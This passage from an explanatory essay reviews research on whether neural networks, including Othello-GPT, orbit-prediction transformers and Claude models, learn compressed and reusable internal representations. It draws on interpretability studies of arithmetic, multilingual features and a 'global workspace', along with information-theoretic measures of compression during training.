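| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Training partly explains the low recall in the first two rows. A network that has only seen efficient routes may well give a legal but wasteful turn a probability below 1 per cent, even if it has a perfect map. The random-walk network is a fairer case, and it still failed the compression test for half the states.

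That failure may also look worse than it is, because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and counted a single disagreement anywhere as failure. If each continuation had 50 turns and the network went wrong on one turn in 2,000, it would pass only about 47 per cent of the time (0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47). When the researchers tested single turns, the same network scored 100 per cent.

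But they also had evidence that the network's mistakes weren't isolated errors. They reconstructed a map from its routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers. A map reconstructed from correct routes that had been randomly corrupted to the same error rate was much closer to the real one.

They then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns. Without detours, 99 per cent of the shortest-route network's trips were valid. This fell to 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of replacement, and to 8 per cent at a 10 per cent chance. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1 per cent rate only about a third of trips would have included a detour. Nearly a third failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made the trip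 invalid. The random-walk network still produced 97 per cent valid trips when they replaced half its turns, and 74 per cent when they replaced three-quarters.

The two copies of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with random legal ones, only 5 per cent of the championship copy's games remained legal, compared with 97 per cent for the other copy. The championship copy's low compression and distinction scores may reflect the fact that a game's history contains information about the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves even when the board is known. But that can't explain why so few of its games remained legal after these detours.

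Vafa and colleagues also tested existing language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. Much stronger models now exist, so this is mainly evidence that a model can solve a type of puzzle without representing it consistently.

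### Which law an orbit model falls back on

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton derived these ellipses from a law of force that also applies to other problems. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like Kepler's account, something like Newton's, or neither.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict their positions. They turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens. On new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

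They then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, but its predictions elsewhere were poor.

In a larger experiment with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search found a different formula in each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law from this predictor's output in all five samples.

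The control had an advantage because the network couldn't infer a planet's mass from its positions. The force is proportional to that mass, but the mass barely affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

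They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that it hadn't learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws, because all five formulas came from the same fine-tuned network. A formula search will partly fit the errors in inaccurate predictions, and those errors differ from sample to sample.

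### Replies that changed the coordinates and the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure partly to the tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions are as unrelated as those for two distant ones, so the network has to learn which are close together. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations only roughly (R² ≈ 0.86), and a network without accurate distances can't compute a force that depends on distance.

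Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved this. With well-chosen settings, these networks then predicted orbits better than token-based networks did, whatever the size of the training set.

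*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) finds that, in a simulated environment called Rayworld, probes recover the state about equally well from networks that receive numbers and networks that receive tokens. Recovery may be especially hard when a coordinate has 7,000 separate tokens.

Better coordinates didn't lead to Newton's law by themselves. When Liu and colleagues' networks could use 100 earlier positions, linear probes read the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the networks could use only the last two positions, the results reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The next position follows approximately from the last two and the acceleration a:

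r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²

Computing the acceleration is a simple way to make the prediction from so little history. Fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise when the history is long, and the networks with long contexts did predict more accurately over many steps.

This shows that a network's design can determine which description it learns, but the evidence that it learned Newton's law is limited. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as roughly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one. A linear probe could therefore recover the components of the force from any network that represented those three positions precisely enough, even if the network had never computed a force.

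The task was also easier than the original, because Liu and colleagues used the same gravitational strength for every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. When the mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the acceleration, so a network limited to two positions couldn't solve the original problem. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their networks would use the force in a new task.

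The long-context networks may not be failures. An ellipse is a compact description that predicts the whole orbit, so a network that used one could have an emergent capability in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. But the ellipse would be less useful than Newton's law for other problems about forces.

### Readable, used and reused

The orbit study also tested whether networks that had learned Othello would use the board in new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on 100 positions at a time, with a random label of 0 or 1 for each board, then had it label other positions. If it used the board, it should have given the same label to two histories that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained network scored 0.71 after the same fine-tuning. The transformer did worse than the untrained network at giving unrelated labels to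 different boards (0.62 against 0.84).

Random labels are an odd test of a board representation, because two boards that differ by one disc should have similar representations. A network that uses such representations will tend to give both boards the same label, which lowers the second score. The results were quite different when the new task was a real question about the board. Pre-training on moves raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent on which colour had more discs, and from 97 to nearly 100 per cent on a comparison along the edges.

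Vafa and colleagues found a partial explanation for the poor scores. The networks tended to give similar labels to different boards that had the same legal moves. They had been trained only to predict legal moves, so it isn't surprising that this grouping strongly influenced what they learned next from a few examples.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from their testing different things:

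| Network | Can a probe read the state? | Does the network use it? | Does it help on a changed or new task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes, shown by interventions | Yes for questions about the board, not for random labels |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Mostly | No intervention, poor consistency | No, detours ruin most trips |
| Taxi, random walks | Yes | No intervention, mixed consistency | Mostly, when detours occur |
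| Orbits, tokens | Positions only roughly | No intervention | No, the forces are wrong |
| Orbits, two earlier positions | Yes, the force | No intervention | Not tested |

Networks also did much better when trained on random games or random walks, which pass through many unusual states, than when trained on expert games or shortest routes. Ordinary text is closer to the expert games, because people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could say. Positive results from random data may therefore be too optimistic a guide to large language models.

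Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the experiments justify such a claim only within the domain where researchers have shown that the network uses the representation. A system can reason well with a model it has acquired yet be unable to acquire another. There is a good case that Othello-GPT has an emergent capability, but it learned only one task, so, like the networks that learned modular addition, it provides no evidence of emergent intelligence.

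## What has been read inside large language models

Unlike Othello-GPT, a large language model performs many kinds of tasks with one set of parameters, so researchers can look for representations that several tasks share. They examine parts of the computation on chosen prompts, because they can't trace the whole model as they did the networks that learned modular addition. Arithmetic is the easiest place to start, because the column rule is a short procedure to compare with what a model does.

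### From neurons to features

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the model. It imitates the layers that process each token position separately, and leaves alone the attention layers, which move information between positions. In place of neurons it has units called features, and its training minimizes

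imitation error + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets the price of using a feature. Few features are therefore active at once, and people can often say what a feature responds to, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers work at Anthropic, and their main subject was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. Their largest transcoder for this model had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

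For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Most of its nodes are active features, and the arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

so the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. They remove the nodes that matter least to the output, then group similar features by hand. The graph describes the imitation, which may not work in the same way as the model. To check it, they suppress or exchange features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

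### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The computation splits into parallel paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95.

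This procedure has no explicit carry because the rough estimate takes its place. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five identifies the right one. For example, an estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features as the model added 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the model uses two largely separate paths, but the exact effect of suppressing a feature is less predictable. When the researchers suppressed the final 9 of 59, the model answered 91, whereas 6 + 6 would have given 92.

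When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before. The model had learned both to add and to describe the column rule, but its description doesn't match the way it adds.

The two-path method is a form of mechanism compression, though a weaker one than the column rule. An idealised version would sort the numbers from 0 to 99 into 20 groups of five and treat each number as the middle of its group. Each number would then be off by at most two and the sum by at most four, so the sum's last digit would be enough to identify the exact answer. The rough path would need a table of 20 × 20 = 400 entries and the last-digit path one of 10 × 10 = 100, for a total of 500. A full table would need 10,000 entries and the column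 rule 200. For three-digit numbers, the two-path method would need 200 × 200 + 100 = 40,100 entries, while the column rule would still need 200.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features that respond to particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, "lookup table" features. It would be natural to see these as a failure to learn a rule, but they show that a network built this way needs some such step. A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). It follows that

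f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The column rule also relies on a small table, so lookup features alone don't show how compressed the method is.

### Heuristics or a helix

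Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". In Ameisen and colleagues' summary of that account, some neurons respond to properties of the numbers being added and others to properties of the result. Some respond to precise values, some to approximate ones, and some only to a remainder such as the last digit. Each neuron adds support to a range of answers, and the correct answer gets the most support overall. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in an 18-layer research model.

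Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account that sounds quite different. They studied three mid-sized language models and found that each represents numbers on a generalized helix. An ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, goes around and up at the same time. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the representations that Kantamneni and Tegmark found track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. We can write such a representation of a number a as

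a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which is at most nine coordinates for any number. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using the Clock procedure found in small networks that learned modular addition. On the circle with T = 10, 36 lies six-tenths of a turn from the start and 59 lies nine-tenths of a turn from it. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle with T = 100, the two turns add up to 95 hundredths. As in the small networks, the other circles help to separate answers that lie close together on this one.

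The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can peak at 6, 16, 26 and so on, so a neuron that responds only near the peaks detects numbers ending in 6. A slower wave can similarly produce a detector for numbers near 60. Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings complementary to the helix, because they started from the steps of the computation while Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the representation of numbers. But some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, can't be described simply in terms of waves. The two studies also examined different models, and even tiny networks that score perfectly on modular addition add in different ways.

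The choice of description matters for compression because a few coordinates and one rule for rotating them would cover every pair of numbers, while a bag of heuristics could be a long list. Kantamneni and Tegmark report strong causal evidence that addition and subtraction use the helix, and some evidence that multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic do too. If so, several operations share one representation of numbers, even if each has its own procedure. Keeping only the helix coordinates preserves much of the models' accuracy at addition. This is encouraging, but weaker than the result for modular addition, where the key variables were enough by themselves.

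### The same addition in a table and a citation

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sums. One was a table of astronomical observations. Each observation period had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45.

Another example was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for the year contained five features that the researchers had also seen in plain sums, along with features specific to journals. When they replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

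This is some of the best evidence of reuse in a large model. As in the test of swapping a carry between ordinary sums and clock times, a component identified in one kind of problem had a specific, predictable effect in another. The model can also use the result of one addition in two ways. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer 9, but they also contribute to the multiplication that gives 27. Features that respond to the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger.

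All these cases involve addition, and none requires the kind of adaptation that the inverse-square law does. The nearest equivalent is recognising that a citation calls for a sum and identifying which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues say they don't yet understand how the model does this, so their finding shows a shared mechanism but not how the model extends it to new cases.

### Features shared across languages

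A model that stored 1,000 pairs of opposites separately in each of 50 languages would need 50,000 entries. With language-independent concepts, it would need only 1,000, plus a way to translate into and out of each language, which it could also use for other tasks.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in English, French and Chinese to complete the same sentence about the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning, so the three computations overlap but are not identical.

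Their interventions are more convincing than the overlap. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing the rest of the task. The model therefore represents the operation, the word and the language partly separately and can recombine them, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by a novel basis. However, the answer did not change to a synonym until the synonym features were about four times as active as normal.

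To see how common such sharing is, the researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs and their translations, and calculated

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while the middle layers had much more overlap between languages. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

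This fits the idea that larger models form more general representations, and Lindsey and colleagues say the abstraction appears to have emerged with scale. The evidence is thin, because two models can't establish a trend and may differ in more than size. Each model also needs its own transcoder, and larger transcoders tend to find narrower features. The shared format in Claude 3.5 Haiku also isn't neutral between languages, since the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

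### Counting characters without saying the number

To break lines at the right place in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, even though its input consists of tokens of varying length. Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model represents this count along a curve, which it uses to place line breaks. The curve may bend through several dimensions, but a single number, the character count, specifies a position on it. The count is also a coarse-grained variable, since many different lines are 40 characters long.

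Whether other tasks can use the same count is a separate question. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on newer Claude models with a technique they call the Jacobian lens. The idea is to find, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in a layer's activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. They calculate

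J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t)

where h is the list of activations and t′ is either the same position as t or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change at one point alters the final layer. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to a single context. Combining J with the model's last step, which turns activations into word scores, gives one direction for each word.

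Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short passages with a fixed line width. On one passage, the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, and compared three tasks:

| Task | Normal output | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the text | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
| State the line's length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | F | S |

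The pattern held across eleven passages. Number words hardly ever appeared in the lens readings while the model was only continuing the text, although it must have been tracking the length. They appeared when a question required the number, even if the answer was only a letter. The model therefore seems to keep the count in one form for line breaks and make it available in a second, more flexible form when a different task needs it. The first form is compressed and the model uses it, but on this evidence it is specialised.

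### A small set of representations that many tasks read

Gurnee and colleagues call the flexible part of the activations the J-space. It contains the patterns formed by adding a few of the word directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space is small in that few of these directions are strongly active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. It still has many dimensions, unlike the representation of the character count, because the word directions together span most of the activation space.

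The researchers compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a little of its information available to many specialised processes. They observed this kind of content from a little over a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers until shortly before the end.

In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it did appear in the lens readings of the middle layers. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

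Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the animal swap changed a step in the reasoning instead of inserting the answer. If it had worked only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. In a calculation with several steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 also reached the top of the readings in Opus 4.5 before the answer, 49.

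A further experiment comes close to testing for screening off. Without using the lens, the researchers extracted a representation of each unstated step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split it into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the remainder worked 6 per cent of the time. For these questions, most of what the model represents about the unstated step makes almost no difference to the answer unless it passes through a few variables.

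The most direct test of reuse applied the same swap to several questions about one subject. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space and asked for the capital, the language and the continent, the model answered for China each time. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 trials when they doubled the strength of the swap.

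The overall success rate of 40 per cent is modest, but results varied widely by category, with country names working best and number words working poorly. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so the model may have been using a representation that the lens misses. The lens has one direction per token, and the direction for a small number's name may not match the representation the model uses to compute with that number. Or the model may compute with small numbers entirely outside the J-space.

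Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space broadly, by removing the ten most active word directions at each position. They kept the directions for words that the model was about to output, so that the removal wouldn't simply block its answer. Sonnet 4.5 could then answer almost no questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on analogies, translation and summaries dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, but it did almost as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and judgements of sentiment. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

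The same split appeared with a passage in Spanish. Swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in the J-space made Sonnet 4.5 name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was present in both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it.

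These results are the closest match so far to the internal use and reuse that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. A few variables carry the information, changing them changes the answer predictably, and several questions draw on the same ones. The match is incomplete because much of what the model does well happens outside these variables. The experiments also show the model reusing a concept such as "France" in familiar questions, but they don't show it applying a principle such as the inverse-square law to a new kind of problem.

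The lens could account for some of the pattern, since it detects only directions connected with words and so tends to find content that a model can report. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Their commentary followed several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the company's researchers revised their report partly in response to the neuroscientists' questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience, which is a separate question from compression.

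### What a very large graph means

The "overwhelmingly large causal graph" that Krakauer and colleagues cite as a reason for doubt comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues said their most consistent finding was the massive complexity behind even simple responses. Krakauer and colleagues see this complexity as a sign of "Rube Goldberg logic", a reference to the cartoonist's absurdly elaborate machines for simple jobs.

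A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

Some of this size comes from the tool. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder with an older type that treats each layer separately. For the same underlying model, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with the older type and 2.3 with theirs. A transcoder can also divide one concept among many features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders seemed to have narrower features. A simple mechanism could therefore look like a collection of special cases, especially with a larger transcoder.

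Attribution graphs can also miss a short procedure completely. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains the word "Aunt" again. Many transformers predict "Sally" by finding the earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it, a rule that works for any pair of words. The rule depends on where the model directs its attention, which attribution graphs treat as fixed and don't explain. The graph for this prompt therefore leaves out the rule and shows little more than arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally".

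The imitation is imperfect as well. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, which the graphs include as nodes that nobody can interpret. In the 18-layer model, replacing the original layers with the transcoder gave the same next token on only half of a set of test prompts, though the set excluded easy ones. When the researchers changed a feature, the imitation predicted the effects reasonably well one layer later but much worse many layers later. The missing part could contain a simple mechanism that connects the visible pieces, or could add more complexity.

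The prompts are also not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as estimates of how common they are. This limits how far the favourable findings about shared features can be generalised, at least as much as it limits the unfavourable ones about complexity.

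Better tools probably won't remove all of the complexity. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". But the attribution graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which look like a memorized association. The researchers found such parallel routes on almost every prompt. A model that has both a general route and a shortcut to the same answer is less compact than one with only the general route, whichever tool we use to describe it.

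Another weakness in Krakauer and colleagues' argument is that an attribution graph covers a single prompt, while mechanism compression concerns a whole family of problems. Hundreds of nodes are a lot for one sum, but would be few if the same nodes handled every sum. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues identified 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition, which has 10,000 possible problems. This is far more features than the column rule requires but fewer than one for every three problems, though the count excludes connections between features. Because transcoders split concepts, Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of sharing they can detect as a lower bound.

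## How much information the representations of large models keep and discard

Attribution graphs and interventions show how a model processes particular prompts. Information measures are less detailed, but they can cover a whole model and thousands of texts at once. Researchers can use them to estimate how much information a model's representations keep about the text it has read, and how that amount changes during training. The simplest such measure, code length, uses only the model's predictions.

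### Prediction as coding

Arithmetic coding encodes a token with probability p in −log₂ p bits. Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second, given the first, a probability of 1/4. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the actual first token gets the interval from 0 to 0.5. The encoder then divides this interval among the possible second tokens in the same way, and the actual second token gets 0.375 to 0.5.

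To send the text, the encoder only has to identify this last stretch. Each bit halves what remains of the line. A 0 selects 0 to 0.5, a 1 then selects 0.25 to 0.5, and another 1 selects 0.375 to 0.5. The code is therefore 011, and its length is −log₂(1/2 × 1/4) = 3 bits. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover both tokens.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, photographs and recorded speech. The largest model they tested was Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original for Chinchilla, two ordinary file compressors (gzip and LZMA2), and a small transformer trained only on Wikipedia.

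| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's own size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

The larger Chinchilla model also compressed images more than PNG did (58.5 per cent of their original size) and speech more than FLAC did (30.3 per cent), although engineers designed those formats for such data. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent. The small transformer more than doubled the size of images and speech, so training on text alone isn't enough to compress them. Delétang and colleagues attribute the large models' success to in-context learning, which lets them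 pick up the statistics of an image from its first few hundred bytes.

Adapting to three kinds of data doesn't require many concepts, though it resembles the breadth that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. LZMA2, which mainly replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, also compresses all three, and the smaller Chinchilla model was only about three percentage points better on images.

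The last column includes the model's size in the compressed size. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Chinchilla model takes up 140 gigabytes. It saves about 15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 on every 100 gigabytes of text, so it would have to compress roughly 950 gigabytes before it made up for its size. Using smaller transformers, Delétang and colleagues found that for each amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which a larger model increases the combined size of the model and the compressed data.

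Counting a network's parameters in the code length, to measure how compressed its mechanism is, can greatly overstate how much information the network contains. The sender and receiver could instead start with the same untrained network and train it identically on the text as it arrives. They would then need to share only the short training program, but each token would take more bits to send until the network learned to predict it. This method, called prequential coding, gives shorter codes when the network learns quickly. It still doesn't show whether the network learned a rule or a collection of special cases.

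Because prediction and compression are equivalent, any compressor can also be used as a generator. We give each possible continuation a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits it adds to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip to complete photographs in this way, with very noisy results. Nobody would say that gzip has an internal representation of the scene, so the fact that language modelling is compression doesn't by itself show that language models have such representations.

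### Code length and benchmark scores

A shorter code does go with better performance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models divide text into different tokens, so they measured code length per character:

bits per character = total bits to encode the text / number of characters

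The test texts were web pages, code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. In each of the three areas, models that needed more bits per character to compress the text had lower average benchmark scores. The relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95.

Huang and colleagues use "intelligence" in their title to mean the average benchmark score. They also left out models that were too weakly trained to do well on the benchmarks, partly because some abilities might not yet have emerged in them. The line therefore gives little evidence about the range in which Wei and colleagues saw sudden jumps, and it is compatible with the thresholds Du and colleagues found.

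The straight line relating compression to scores may be only part of a curve. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested code models on several programming languages and types of task. The logarithm of the score fell linearly as bits per character rose (correlation −0.956), so saving a tenth of a bit per character multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. They also found that scores can depend heavily on formatting. On one coding benchmark, 136 of a small model's processed answers were empty before brief training on answer formats, and one was empty afterwards.

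Whichever curve is right, it relates one outward measure to another and doesn't show how a model represents information internally. The stored table of sums and the column rule, for example, have the same code length. Changes outside the model can also shorten the code. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, connected language models to tools, document search and rule checkers, and code length fell in all five of their settings. In chess, software can rule out illegal moves, which leaves fewer possibilities to encode even if the model's own representation of the board doesn't improve.

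### Estimating what the activations retain

Conklin and colleagues measured the activations themselves. For each position in a text, X is what the model has read, Y is the text that follows and Z is the activations at that position. They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and define

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

If the ratio is 1, the activations carry as much information about what follows as about what came before. Conklin and colleagues take this to mean that the model has discarded everything it doesn't need for prediction.

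Information in lists of thousands of numbers is hard to measure, so they used an approximation:

1. Run the model on 10,000 texts from a broad crawl of the web, and record the activations for every token in each layer.
2. Rescale each list of activations to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
3. Pick 100 reference directions at random. Divide each list among them, with the largest shares going to the directions closest to it.
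4. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate their entropy as a fraction of the maximum. The result is near 1 if the activations point in many directions and near 0 if they nearly all point the same way.
5. Repeat step 4 separately for each token in the vocabulary, using only the activations recorded when the model read that token.

The information about the input is then the overall entropy minus the average entropy for a known token:

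I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σₓ P(x) H(Z | X = x)

Suppose there were only four reference directions. If the activations as a whole covered all four evenly, H(Z) would be 1. If the activations for any one token covered only two, evenly, the second term would be 1/2, so I(X;Z) would also be 1/2. To estimate I(Y;Z), Conklin and colleagues group the activations by the token that follows. They also repeat both calculations with groups of two, three or four tokens (bigrams, trigrams and quadgrams).

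### Expansion and compression during training

OLMo2 is a family of open models whose developers released many intermediate versions from training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the input and the output rose at first. As the loss began to level off, the model started to lose information about the input token but kept its information about the output, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path.

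The 1-billion-parameter model went through the expansion, but then oscillated for much of the remaining training and slowly moved away from the ideal. Compared with those of the larger models, its representations also held proportionally more information about the current token and less about the tokens before it.

Krakauer and colleagues would like to see a change in internal organisation that occurs only in larger models. But size alone doesn't explain the change. In Pythia, an older family of open models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed its representations, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding its representations late in training. The Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest of the three OLMo2 models. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model needed more training, and that the smaller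 one was able to compress because it had less data to represent. Compression may depend on the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, though two families with different training methods are weak evidence for that.

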